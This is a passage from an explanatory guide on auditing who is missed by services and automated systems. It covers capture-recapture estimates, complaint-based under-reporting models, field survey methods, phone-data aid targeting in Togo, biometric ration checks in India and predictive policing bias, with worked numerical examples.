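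The Bureau also has a check that needs no matching, which uses births, deaths and migration to estimate how many people of each age there should be. This put the undercount of children under five at 5.4 percent, compared with 2.79 percent in the follow-up survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Detailed Coverage Estimates for the 2020 Census Released Today* (2022) attributes the gap to differences in method. One plausible explanation is that parents who leave a baby off the census form may also forget to mention the baby to the survey interviewer. That would increase the share of children listed in the survey who match a census record, making the undercount look too small. Statisticians call this *correlation bias*, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Post-Enumeration Surveys* lists research on reducing it.

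The survey also left out remote parts of Alaska and everyone in shared accommodation such as nursing homes and college dormitories. The pandemic delayed the interviews, so people had to remember further back. The share of households that interviewers failed to reach rose from 3.6 percent in 2010 to 16.8 percent. The published margins of error cover only random sampling error, not bad matches, faulty memories or dependence.

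The Bureau published no results for cities or counties because the sample was too small. An auditor who uses the national rates to correct a city's population therefore assumes that the census was as incomplete there as it was nationwide.

### Lists that reach different people

In an example from Das and colleagues, people in region A have a 90 percent chance of being on the first list and a 10 percent chance of being on the second, and in region B the chances are reversed. With 1,000 people in each region, both lists have 1,000 names, but only 180 people are on both. The formula gives 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 180, or about 5,600 people, when there are actually 2,000. Applied to each region separately, it gives exactly 1,000.

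Dividing people by region is easy, but also dividing them by age, sex and year soon produces groups so small that the lists don't overlap at all. Das and colleagues instead use a person's characteristics to estimate how likely they are to be on each list, and can use machine learning to do it. They also correct the final estimate so that errors in these probabilities largely multiply instead of adding up. Roughly, two errors of 10 percent affect the final estimate about as much as one error of 1 percent.

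Researchers used the method to estimate how many killings and disappearances different groups were responsible for in Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. The estimate still requires two of the lists to be independent among people with the same recorded characteristics. If some families were too frightened to speak to anyone, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from other families, the true number is probably higher than the estimate.

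### What a third list adds

A third list contains some of the people whom the other two both missed, so the auditor can use it to measure dependence between those two. Dulce Rubio and colleagues used three lists of people killed by traumatic injury in Gaza between October 7, 2023, and June 30, 2024, which Jamaluddine and colleagues had compiled for an earlier study. Hospitals had recorded 22,347 deaths, an online survey by the Gaza health ministry 7,581, and obituaries on social media 3,190. Removing duplicates left 29,271 people.

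The two-list formula gives about 79,700 deaths for the hospital and survey lists, 52,000 for the hospital and obituary lists, and 44,100 for the survey and obituary lists. At most one of these totals can be right, so the formula's assumptions must fail for at least two of the pairs. How all three lists overlap is more informative.

| | In the survey | Not in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Obituary, on the hospital list | 197 | 1,173 |
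| Obituary, not on the hospital list | 351 | 1,469 |
| No obituary, on the hospital list | 1,929 | 19,048 |
| No obituary, not on the hospital list | 5,104 | Unknown |

Of the people with an obituary, 197 were on both of the other lists, 1,469 were on neither, 1,173 were on only one, and 351 were on only the other. If the hospital and survey lists were independent, the ratio (197 × 1,469) ÷ (1,173 × 351) would be about 1. It is 0.70, so the two lists had fewer people in common than chance would produce, perhaps because families had less reason to report a death that a hospital had already recorded. The small overlap also explains why that pair of lists gave the highest total.

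The usual three-list assumption is that the same ratio applies to people without an obituary. Then (1,929 × unknown) ÷ (19,048 × 5,104) = 0.70, which makes the unknown number about 35,400 and the total about 64,700. This assumption allows any two lists to depend on each other, as long as the strength of that dependence is the same whether or not someone is on the third. A fourth list would allow a weaker assumption, but some assumption is always needed because the number of people on no list is always unknown.

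Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated 64,260 deaths. Dulce Rubio and colleagues let the pattern vary with sex, age and month of death, and estimated 59,441, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 50,708 to 68,173. They also handled missing details differently. Two-thirds of the people known only from obituaries had no age or no month of death on record, and earlier researchers had filled such gaps with statistical guesses before estimating the total. In simulations with a true population of 5,000, filling the gaps first produced errors of more than 800 people when many details were missing. The new method's errors stayed around 100, though the simulated data met its missing-at-random assumption.

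The official count for the period was 37,877. The new estimate is 57 percent higher, which would mean the official count missed 36 percent of the deaths. (Dulce Rubio and colleagues give the excess as about 26 percent, but this doesn't fit their figures.) Even the new estimate could be too low. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* mentions people missing under rubble as a possible gap in the official figures. If an entire family died together, there may have been nobody left to answer the survey or write an obituary.

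A household survey provides a check that doesn't rely on overlapping lists. It estimated that more than 75,000 people were killed in the first 15 months of the war, compared with the 49,000 announced by health officials at the time (Ayyub, 2026, Reuters). The survey's figure is 53 percent higher, which is close to the capture-recapture result, although the two estimates cover different periods. Sergio DellaPergola and Mark Zlochin argue that flaws in the survey's method could undermine its findings, according to *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (Eyal, 2026).

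### Auditing an AI-run service with a second list

Suppose the city with the rent problem introduces a chatbot that takes applications for help. The city has the names of eligible people who used the chatbot, but no list of those who didn't. An auditor needs a second list made without using the chatbot, such as eligible households that a tenants' organisation found by going door to door. The auditor should count only applications made before the visit, because some people will apply after hearing about the chatbot on their doorstep.

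| | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people who used the chatbot | 3,000 | 500 |
| Eligible people the organisation found | 400 | 300 |
| On both lists | 240 | 60 |
| Chatbot's coverage | 60% | 20% |
| Estimated number of eligible people | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Eligible people the chatbot missed | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Coverage is the share of people on the organisation's list who had used the chatbot, which was 240 of 400 for English speakers and 60 of 300 for Spanish speakers. The chatbot missed the same number of people in each group, but they were 40 percent of eligible English speakers and 80 percent of eligible Spanish speakers. Comparing approval rates among applicants would not show this difference.

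Small overlaps make the estimate imprecise. If the 300 Spanish speakers were a random sample, the margin of error on the 20 percent coverage would be about 4.5 points, so the number of eligible Spanish speakers could be between about 2,000 and 3,200. The organisation may also miss the same people the chatbot misses, such as tenants who rent a room without a contract. The auditor should therefore ask who could not have appeared on either list, and report the coverage as a likely maximum if there are many such people.

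When a full register does exist, the auditor can guarantee independence by drawing the second list at random. Ge, Zhang and colleagues call this random list an "anchor stream" in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022). They wanted to know how many breast cancer patients in a Georgia registry had seen their cancer return. Routine reports identified only some of these patients, so the researchers drew 200 patients at random from the registry and had trained staff check their medical records.

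A hospital could estimate how many sick patients a diagnostic model misses by examining a random sample of all its patients. For example, a model might flag 300 of 10,000 patients as having a disease. Doctors then examine a random 500 patients, or 1 in 20, and find 10 with the disease whom the model had not flagged. Those 10 represent about 200 in the whole hospital. If the sample also shows that 80 percent of flagged patients have the disease, the estimated total is 0.8 × 300 + 200 = 440, of whom the model found 240, or 55 percent. This estimate covers everyone on the hospital's register, including patients whose records were too thin for the model to use, but not sick people who never became patients.

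### When nobody complains

Many organisations rely on complaints to learn what has gone wrong. If residents of one neighbourhood complain less than those of another, they may have fewer problems or be less likely to report them, and the number of complaints alone doesn't show which. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate the two explanations by using repeat reports of the same incident.

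When a tree falls across a pavement, the city doesn't know how long it lay there before someone first reported it. After that first report, the city can record how often other people report the same tree. If reports come in at a steady average rate, the average wait for the first report equals the average time between later ones. The city can therefore use the time between repeat reports to estimate the delay before the first.

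For each incident, the clock starts at the first report, which doesn't count towards the total. It stops when an inspector arrives or after a fixed period, 100 days in the main analysis. The reporting rate is then:

reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ total days on the clock

Calculating the average delay before a first report doesn't require knowing how many incidents happened. If one neighbourhood's incidents produce 200 repeat reports over 1,000 incident-days, the rate is 0.2 a day and the average delay is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 days. If another neighbourhood has 50 repeat reports over the same number of incident-days, the rate is 0.05 a day and the average delay is 20 days.

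The city has to choose carefully when to stop counting reports. If it stopped just before the second report of each problem, it would count no repeats in any neighbourhood, however readily residents reported problems. Liu and colleagues prove that the calculation works as long as the stopping time depends on the reporting rate only through the reports already received. An inspector can therefore hurry to a tree because five people have called without biasing the estimate.

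The same model can also be used to estimate how many incidents go unreported. If every problem lasts 10 days, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−0.2 × 10), or 14 percent, in the first neighbourhood and e^(−0.05 × 10), or 61 percent, in the second. If each neighbourhood has reported 100 incidents, the first has had about 116 and the second about 254.

### Fallen trees in New York and burst hydrants in Chicago

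Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. After cleaning the data, they had 81,638 incidents. They compared incidents of the same type, with similar risk and trees in similar condition, and estimated these average delays before the first report:

| Type of problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
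| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111 days | 221 days |

People reported dangerous problems sooner. Reporting rates differed between neighbourhoods by as much as a factor of three. They were higher in neighbourhoods with denser populations, higher incomes, and larger shares of college graduates and white residents. Each association was modest on its own. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in the white share of residents was associated with a 5.8 percent higher reporting rate.

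Delays in reporting add to delays in repairs. The city dealt with the most dangerous tree problems within 2 days of the damage in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. Liu and colleagues suggest that the parks department prioritize incidents that probably happened first, rather than those reported first, and inspect areas where people report less without waiting for reports. The department was considering both changes.

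The Chicago analysis covered 949,352 requests about streets and water. People reported open fire hydrants fastest. As in New York, reporting was faster in denser areas and slower in areas with a larger share of Black residents. Some other associations differed between the two cities, so an auditor can't assume that a pattern from one city holds in another.

The New York result depends on the adjustments. In the raw data, Manhattan had the fewest reports per incident of any borough, 1.12 compared with 1.31 in Queens. One reason is that inspectors usually reached Manhattan incidents within about two days, which left less time for repeat reports. The model also estimates that about two-thirds of incidents could never have drawn a second report, for example because the first was a request to prune a tree, so repeat reports can't show how long people waited to report those incidents.

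Liu and colleagues tested their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York around noon on August 4, 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Because the researchers knew roughly when the storm damage had happened, they could compare the actual delays over the next ten days with the model's predictions. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore good for comparing types of incident and neighbourhoods, but not for estimating how long a particular tree has been lying there.

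Even this test included only damage that somebody reported. Where nobody reports anything, the measurement period never begins, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A group that never reports can also go unnoticed within a neighbourhood that reports a lot. Suppose 100 incidents happen on streets where people report at a rate of 0.2 a day, and another 100 happen in the courtyards of buildings whose tenants never call the city. The estimated delay is still 5 days, because the calculation leaves out all 100 courtyard incidents.

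### AI complaint channels and incident databases

The method needs incidents that several people can come across and report independently. Liu and colleagues say it suits software bugs but not private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. Some AI failures are like software bugs. If the city's chatbot gives the wrong deadline to everyone who asks in Spanish, each of those users could report it.

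The city could then compare languages. If faults in the English answers draw 200 repeat reports over 1,000 fault-days and faults in the Spanish answers draw 50 over the same number, English faults go unreported for 5 days on average and Spanish faults for 20. The difference might only reflect the number of users, since a quarter as many Spanish speakers would file a quarter as many reports even if they were just as willing to complain. Dividing by the number of users as well would show whether the complaint form is the problem. In either case, the Spanish speakers would have had wrong answers for four times as long, so the city should test the Spanish version itself instead of waiting for complaints.

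This requires the operator to keep duplicate complaints, link them to the same fault, and record when each one arrived and when staff fixed the fault. Many help desks instead close duplicates to tidy the queue. The operator also needs a way to recognise repeat complaints from one person, since five messages from the same user are not five independent reports.

But most of the harms in the earlier sections are private. When a lender wrongly refuses Ruth, no passer-by can report it, so there will be no repeat reports. If she throws away the leaflet, she doesn't even have a refusal to complain about. Only people who already use an app can press its complaint button, so a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that the system excludes nobody.

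Public databases of AI incidents have a similar problem. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, for example, both draw largely on news reports. Counting repeat stories can't replace counting repeat complaints, because journalists pick up stories from each other. Capture-recapture is also risky. If two databases held 600 and 500 incidents, with 300 in common, the formula would give an estimated total of 1,000. That would probably be too low, because widely reported incidents are likely to enter both databases, and it would omit any incident that no journalist could have learned about.

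Matching is also harder for incidents than for people. One database might record a faulty benefits system as a single incident, while another has a separate entry for each family that lost money. A count of incidents doesn't show how many people were harmed, either. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses this problem for migrant deaths with a model that uses overlapping lists to estimate both the number of unrecorded incidents and the number of deaths in them.

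The estimated number of people harmed can depend heavily on the size of the unrecorded incidents. Suppose an auditor estimates that 100 AI incidents went unrecorded, and the recorded ones harmed 200 people each on average. If the unrecorded incidents were as large, they harmed 20,000 people. But large incidents are more likely to make the news, and if the unrecorded ones harmed only 10 people each, the total is 1,000. To tell which total is closer, the auditor would need at least one list that includes small incidents, such as the case files of a legal clinic.

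## How do field surveys find people who are on no list?

Overlapping lists give no information about a family that stays away from every office in the city. To count that family, someone has to go where people live and ask. Public health workers have done this for decades because a clinic's records describe only the people who came in.

### From a service existing to a person benefiting

In 1978 Tanahashi divided the coverage of a health service into five stages, and a person can drop out at any of them. The middle column below gives the definitions from *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar*, and the right-hand column applies them to the city's rent chatbot.

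| Stage | Whom it counts | A tenant who needs help with rent |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | People for whom the service is available | The chatbot works in her language |
| Accessibility | People who can use it | She has a phone and a connection |
| Acceptability | People willing to use it | She trusts the city with her details |
| Contact | People who use it | She completes an application |
| Effectiveness | People who receive effective care | The money arrives before she is evicted |

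The city's records begin at the fourth stage. If few Spanish speakers apply, the records can't show whether the chatbot's Spanish is bad or the tenants fear the city. A better translation would help only in the first case. UNICEF, the World Health Organization and the World Bank adapted the model in 2002 for planning health budgets, and analysts have since used it in more than 50 countries, according to *Evaluating health service coverage in Ghana’s Volta Region*. Researchers also use the stages to sort the reasons people give for going without care. For example, *Towards leaving no one behind in North Macedonia* lists a shortage of clinics, a lack of outreach and poor ambulance services under availability.

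Health agencies now put much of their effort into finding "zero-dose" children, who have had no routine vaccine. In practice, they count as zero-dose any child who has not had a first dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated there were about 14 million such children in 2024.

Clinic records are a poor guide to where unvaccinated children live. Suppose a district has 1,000 infants, of whom 800 get the first dose and 720 get the third. The clinic's records show a 10 percent dropout rate, although 280 infants lack full protection and 200 of those have no record. A nurse can phone the parents of the 80 who dropped out, but she has no phone number for the parents of the other 200.

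### Sampling places instead of names

A surveyor who has no list of people can use a map. The national statistical office has usually divided the country into small census areas, so the surveyor draws some areas at random and then draws households within each. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) uses a survey of this kind from Togo, in West Africa. In 2018 and 2019, Togo's national statistics institute drew 540 of about 6,000 areas, giving more populous areas a higher chance, and then picked 12 households at random in each.

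This gives every household the same chance of an interview. Suppose a country has 1.2 million households. An area with 200 of them has a 9 percent chance of being one of the 540 selected (540 × 200 ÷ 1,200,000), and each household there then has a 6 percent chance of being one of the 12 interviewed, for an overall chance of 0.54 percent. In an area with 100 households, the two chances are 4.5 and 12 percent, which also gives 0.54 percent overall. Ruth would have the same chance as her neighbours whether or not she had a credit file.

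The calculation depends on the size of each area, and Togo's sizes came from a census in 2011. If migrants have since increased an area from 100 households to 300, each household's chance of selection falls to 0.18 percent. Interviewers can correct this by listing the homes again when they arrive and giving each interview there three times the weight. A settlement that has grown up where the census found nobody has no chance of selection, so this correction can't account for it. People who sleep in cars or move between friends' sofas are also easy to miss.

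Interviewing neighbours is cheap but less informative, because neighbours tend to be alike. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (households per area − 1) × similarity of neighbours

Similarity between neighbours runs from 0, if they are no more alike than strangers, to 1, if they are identical. With a similarity of 0.1 and 12 households per area, the design effect is 2.1, so the 6,171 usable interviews in Togo would be about as informative as 2,900 from a simple random sample.

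### Deciding with 19 households

A vaccination manager supervising 40 areas may care more about where to send a team next week than about the exact coverage in each area. *Lot quality assurance sampling* suits that decision. It comes from factories, where inspectors tested a few items to decide whether to accept or reject a whole batch, or lot. Health workers who use it commonly visit 19 randomly chosen households in an area and pass the area if at least 13 are covered.

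If the true coverage is p, the chance of passing is the sum, for every k from 13 to 19, of

C(19, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(19 − k)

where C(19, k) is the number of ways to choose k households out of 19.

| True coverage | Chance that the area passes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 93% |
| 65% | 48% |
| 50% | 8% |

An area with 80 percent coverage therefore fails about 7 percent of the time, and one with 50 percent passes about 8 percent of the time. Areas between those levels can be almost as likely to pass as to fail, so the rule works only if the manager can accept mistakes about these areas. Combining the visits from five areas of equal size gives 95 households, enough to estimate their joint coverage to within about 10 percentage points.

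A more serious weakness for an audit of exclusion is that the method can pass an area where a whole group is missed. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of an area's households and none of them are covered, while 89 percent of the other households are. Overall coverage is 80 percent, so the area will probably pass. The 19 visits will include about two minority households on average, and there is a 14 percent chance (0.9^19) that they will include none. An auditor who suspects that the service misses a particular group should draw a separate sample of that group.

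### People who have no address or hide it

Door-to-door surveys miss people who have no home or won't open the door to a stranger. *Respondent-driven sampling*, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997, needs no list of names because members of the hidden group recruit one another. The researcher interviews a few members and gives each of them about three numbered coupons to pass to others. Anyone who brings in a coupon gets a payment for the interview and new coupons, and the person who recruited them gets a smaller payment.

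People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so the researcher gives them less weight. If d is the number of group members a person knows, and y is 1 if the chatbot turned her away and 0 if it didn't, then:

share turned away = sum of (y ÷ d) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ d)

Suppose 100 undocumented tenants take part. Sixty of them know 20 other undocumented tenants each, and the chatbot turned away 12 of these 60. The other 40 know only 5 each, and the chatbot turned away 24 of them. The raw share turned away is 36 percent. Weighting each tenant by 1 divided by the number of others they know gives (12 ÷ 20 + 24 ÷ 5) ÷ (60 ÷ 20 + 40 ÷ 5) = 5.4 ÷ 11, or 49 percent.

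The formula assumes that people choose at random which of their contacts get the coupons, but they usually choose people like themselves. If the first interviews are all with Spanish speakers who know no Vietnamese speakers, the coupons may never reach a Vietnamese speaker, and weighting the answers can't make up for people missing from the sample. The method also can't reach someone who knows nobody in the group, who may need help most. It estimates shares of the group but not the group's size.

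The *network scale-up* method does estimate size, and it does so without contacting the hidden group. Anthropologists developed it after the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, when the number of dead was in dispute. The researcher asks ordinary residents how many people they know, and how many of those belong to the group:

size of group = population × group members known to respondents ÷ all people known to respondents

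Suppose 1,000 respondents in a city of 500,000 adults know 300 people each and together report 600 acquaintances who sleep in their cars. The estimated number of people in the city who sleep in their cars is 500,000 × 600 ÷ 300,000 = 1,000.

The main bias comes from secrecy. Someone who sleeps in her car may tell nobody at work. If only half of such people's acquaintances know, a survey will estimate 1,000 people when the true number is 2,000. Isolation also lowers the estimate, because fewer respondents will know someone who has few acquaintances. Both biases are worst for the most hidden groups. A researcher can reduce them by asking some members of the group how many people they know and how many of those know their situation, but then loses the advantage of not having to contact the group.

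### Phone data and emergency cash in Togo

Togo's household survey proved useful for a purpose nobody had planned. When the COVID-19 lockdown began in April 2020, the government launched Novissi, a programme that paid about $20 a month to people who registered by phone. Novissi first paid informal workers in and around the capital. The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units, but it had no register of household incomes and could pay only 29 percent of those who registered.

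Aiken and colleagues helped the government choose them. The researchers surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers, estimated each one's poverty from the answers, and trained a model to predict it from phone records, including when and where people called. The model then scored every active subscriber. To test the model, they compared how many of the poorest 29 percent it would have selected with how many other rules would have selected.

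| Rule for choosing recipients | Selected, per 100 of the poorest |
|---|---|
| Phone model | 47 |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) first | 41 |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 39 |
| Poorest cantons first | 33 |
| At random | 30 |
| Informal workers first, as in the capital | 22 |

The phone model was the best of the available rules, but it still missed 53 percent of the people it was meant to identify. This error rate leaves out people without phones, because the survey was conducted by phone. Even among subscribers, the poorest were identified using an estimate that captures only about half of the variation in household consumption.

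The earlier household survey, which had sampled places, suggests who was missing. In rural areas, 71 percent of men owned a phone, compared with 33 percent of women. Aiken and colleagues checked whether the model wrongly rejected women more often than men, and found that it did not. But they checked only heads of household with a number in the phone records, so, like the hiring audits in New York, the check left out people who were missing from the data. Some people who didn't own a phone could still use one. At least one person had a phone in 77 percent of rural households, and several people could register through the same handset with their own SIM cards.

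Besides a phone, people needed a voter ID, which about 13 percent of adults lacked by the electoral commission's count. From the paper's other figures, we can estimate how 100 of the poorest registered voters in the eligible cantons would have fared, assuming they behaved like other voters there.

| Step | People left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Registered to vote | 100 | |
| Tried to sign up | 40 | 60 |
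| Completed the sign-up | 29 | 11 |
| Had used the SIM card enough to get a score | 21 | 8 |
| Selected by the model | 13 | 8 |

The model's mistakes account for 8 of the 87 people lost. It does better in this table than in the last because it found 61 percent of the poorest among people who had managed to sign up. A perfect model would have raised the total from 13 to 21, but most of the 87 were lost before anybody had a score. The 60 include people without phones, people who had not heard of Novissi and people who had heard of it and didn't try. The numbers are rough. For instance, those who tried to sign up were somewhat poorer than average, so more than 13 may have got through.

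How a programme treats people without phones can matter as much as its model. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested this with data from an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, in a simulation where 84 percent of households had a phone. Ranking by phone data was almost as accurate as ranking by a survey of possessions or spending when households without phones came first in the queue, but barely better than choosing at random when they came last. Putting them first is easy to program and a sensible default where having no phone is a sign of poverty.

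Not all of the follow-up programmes have done this. In southern Bangladesh, the charity GiveDirectly used phone data to choose the poorest 21 percent of households for transfers that began in January 2024. Slides by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues list the 4 percent of households without phones as ineligible. If all of those households were among the poorest 21 percent, the programme excluded nearly a fifth of its target group before it scored anyone. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, still identifies households without phones as a gap in this kind of targeting.

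Surveys were also needed to learn whether the money helped. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of Novissi in which recipients told interviewers that they had more secure access to food and better mental health. Estimates from the phone data did not show similar gains, even though related models had predicted wealth well. A ministry that relied on phone data alone could have concluded that the payments did nothing.

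### Fingerprints, faces and food rations in India

In Togo, people had to get into a new programme. An automated check can also remove people from a programme they already use. India's public distribution system provides cheap grain to poor households through local ration shops. The state of Jharkhand began requiring shops to match a customer's fingerprint to Aadhaar, the national identity database, before handing over grain. The state wanted to stop dealers from recording sales to people who had never come.

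Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change with a large randomised experiment in which some areas got the new fingerprint machines before others. Interviewers asked households what they had received, because a shop's machine records nothing when a family stays away. The fingerprint check alone did not reduce theft. The average household received about as much as before, but households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10 percent of the value of their rations. Such a loss is easy to miss in an average, because if a fifth of households were unlinked, a 10 percent loss for them would lower the average by only 2 percent.

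The state later used the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should have left, and cut its deliveries accordingly. Corruption then fell, but dealers passed part of the cut on to customers. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms, and they put much of the blame on how the state managed the change. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by Drèze and several colleagues, argues that Muralidharan's team summarised its own findings misleadingly. The critics think the short period of reduced deliveries did not change the basic diagnosis of "pain without gain". The two sides disagree more about whether the fall in corruption should count in the reform's favour than about who lost food.

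India has since extended these checks from fingerprints to faces. Since July 2025, government childcare centres have had to match a woman's face to her registered photograph, using the Poshan Tracker phone app, before giving her the take-home food meant for pregnant women, new mothers and small children. A match can fail because of a poor camera, a weak signal or an old photograph. The app can count failed matches, but its records don't distinguish a woman who gave up after two wasted trips from one who no longer wanted the food. Following the Jharkhand study, researchers could tell them apart by introducing the check in some randomly chosen areas first, interviewing women at home in areas with and without the check, and reporting the results separately for those who had trouble registering. They should choose women by where they live, because a list of registered women leaves out those who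 never got onto it.

### What crime victims tell surveyors

Police records have a similar gap, since a crime enters them only if somebody reports it and an officer writes it down. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites evidence from Kensington that residents of racially mixed areas were less willing to report crimes, while white working-class residents reported them but the police tended to reject their complaints. Victim surveys avoid both problems by asking a random sample of people what has happened to them and whether they told the police. In the American survey for 2018, victims had reported 63 percent of robberies but only 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults.

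Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, used such a survey to study what happens when a model learns from reported crime. Developers of predictive policing software had defended it by saying that they used victims' reports, which don't depend on where the police make arrests. Reporting rates for each part of a single city are rare, but the researchers found them for Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 randomly chosen residents across 19 districts. The figures below are for the first half of 2014.

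| District | Victims, per 1,000 residents | Share who told the police | Victims in police data, per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 180 | 13% | 23 |
| Antonio Nariño | 150 | 33% | 50 |
| Kennedy | 130 | 28% | 36 |

Usaquén had the most victims per resident of any district but the lowest reporting rate. In police data, it would seem the safest of these three.

Akpinar and colleagues then simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, deleted the unreported crimes and trained a model similar to one sold by the company PredPol. In the model, each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby, as an earthquake would. Every day the model picked the 50 kilometre-wide squares of the city with the highest predicted crime. When it learned from all crimes, it picked about the right number of squares in every district. When it learned from reported crimes alone, it picked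 20 percent of the right number in Usaquén but 126 percent in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district where few victims report crimes, needed 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy before the model would pick it. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes, had the same fault.

Dividing each square's predicted crime by its district's reporting rate brought the number of squares selected in each district closer to the truth, but they were often the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén have 10 crimes each. With a 13 percent reporting rate, the police would expect to hear of one or two in each, but by chance they might hear of three in one and none in the other. Dividing by 0.13 turns these into 23 and 0. To fix this, a city would need a reporting rate for every square, which would mean separate surveys in hundreds of tiny areas.

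This was a simulation, so it is good evidence of how the error arises but little evidence of its size in any real police force. Victim surveys also have gaps. They reach people where they live, which may be across the city from where the crime happened, and they leave out homeless victims. Auditors also shouldn't guess which areas under-report. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which Black victims of assaults by Black offenders were the most likely to go to the police.

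Researchers still often work without such surveys. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses data from Baltimore, assumes that the police database contains every crime and acknowledges among its limitations that this is untrue. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses only police records to look for places whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar places. Its method doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records, and it would miss under-reporting that was the same in all the similar places. But it could help a city decide where to send interviewers first.

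### Cost and small groups

The cost of a field survey rises quickly as the group gets smaller. If one household in 200 belongs to the group, an auditor who wants 100 interviews has to knock on about 20,000 doors. At $10 a door, that is $200,000, or $2,000 per interview. Concentrating on areas where the group is common saves money, but it misses members who live elsewhere and may have different problems.

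Even a large survey can have too few people in each district for an auditor to make precise local estimates. If the Bogotá survey had split its 10,000 participants evenly, each district would have had about 526. In Usaquén, about 95 of them would have been victims, and the margin of error on the 13 percent reporting rate would be nearly 7 points. The true rate could then be anywhere from 6 to 20 percent, so the correct multiplier for reported crime could be anywhere from 5 to 16.

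In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of choosing who receives aid in Bangladesh and Togo: phone data, household surveys and selection by the community. A survey of household characteristics was the most accurate, but phone data was more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen. For example, screening 100,000 households at $5 a visit would cost $500,000. That is more than the whole of a $300,000 budget, which could give $300 to 1,000 households, but only about 3 percent of a $15 million budget, which could give $300 to 50,000. The researchers estimate that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes.

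Programmes that use phone data still need fieldwork. In Togo, when both the model and the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of correct selections fell by 10 to 14 percent, nearly as much as the model had gained over choosing people by where they live. A programme therefore has to pay for regular new surveys. It also has to find people without phones, whose addresses a phone company can't supply.

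### When the search puts people at risk

Some people are on no list because they deliberately stay off lists. An undocumented tenant who answers a survey interviewer tells a stranger where she lives and why she avoids the city government. If immigration authorities get her answers, the survey will have harmed her more than the AI system did.

The usual safeguards limit what the file contains. Coupons in respondent-driven sampling carry numbers, so the researcher can link a recruit to a recruiter without knowing either's name. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues replaced each phone number with a code before analysing the records, kept the data on secure servers with restricted access, and obtained people's consent before matching their survey answers to their calls. They warn that someone with bad intentions can often still identify some people in such a dataset, because a person's pattern of movements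 can be distinctive enough to single them out.

Interviewers can also ask a dangerous question without learning for certain whose true answer is yes. In a *randomised response* survey, each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 560 of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 did so because of the coin. The other 60 came from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so the estimated share is 12 percent. The survey needs several times as many people as a direct question for the same precision, and it works only if they trust that the coin toss protects them.

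Leaving out names does not protect a group whose members live close together. During the Second World War, the U.S. Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by small area, without names, and the army used them to plan the removal of those residents to camps. An auditor can reduce this danger by publishing results only for large areas, destroying the detailed file on a fixed date, or having a tenants' organisation run the survey and hand over only totals. The network scale-up method is safer still, because it produces one number for the whole city and nobody has to identify a hidden person.

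Before starting, the auditor should apply the earlier test of harm to the survey and ask what the people it finds would gain. If the city has promised to open a service that doesn't ask about immigration status, it could use an estimate of how many tenants need the service to decide how many staff to assign. If the city has no plans to change anything, the tenants would take the risk and gain nothing, so the auditor should not survey them.

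## How can auditors find people who never saw the offer or never applied?

An auditor can start from the offer instead of going door to door, and check who saw it, where the applications came from and whether the application process kept people out. These methods won't identify Ruth, but they can show whether people like her are missing for a reason that the lender, or the platform that carries its ads, could change.

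### Why a low application rate proves little

Since people who don't apply leave no record with the lender, an auditor can see only that one group sent fewer applications than another. The number of applications depends on four things:

applications = people who qualify × share who see the offer × share of those who want it × share of those who are not put off

Suppose 800 people from one group apply and 400 from another. Any of the last four rows below could explain the second number.

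| | Qualify | See the offer | Want it | Not put off | Apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
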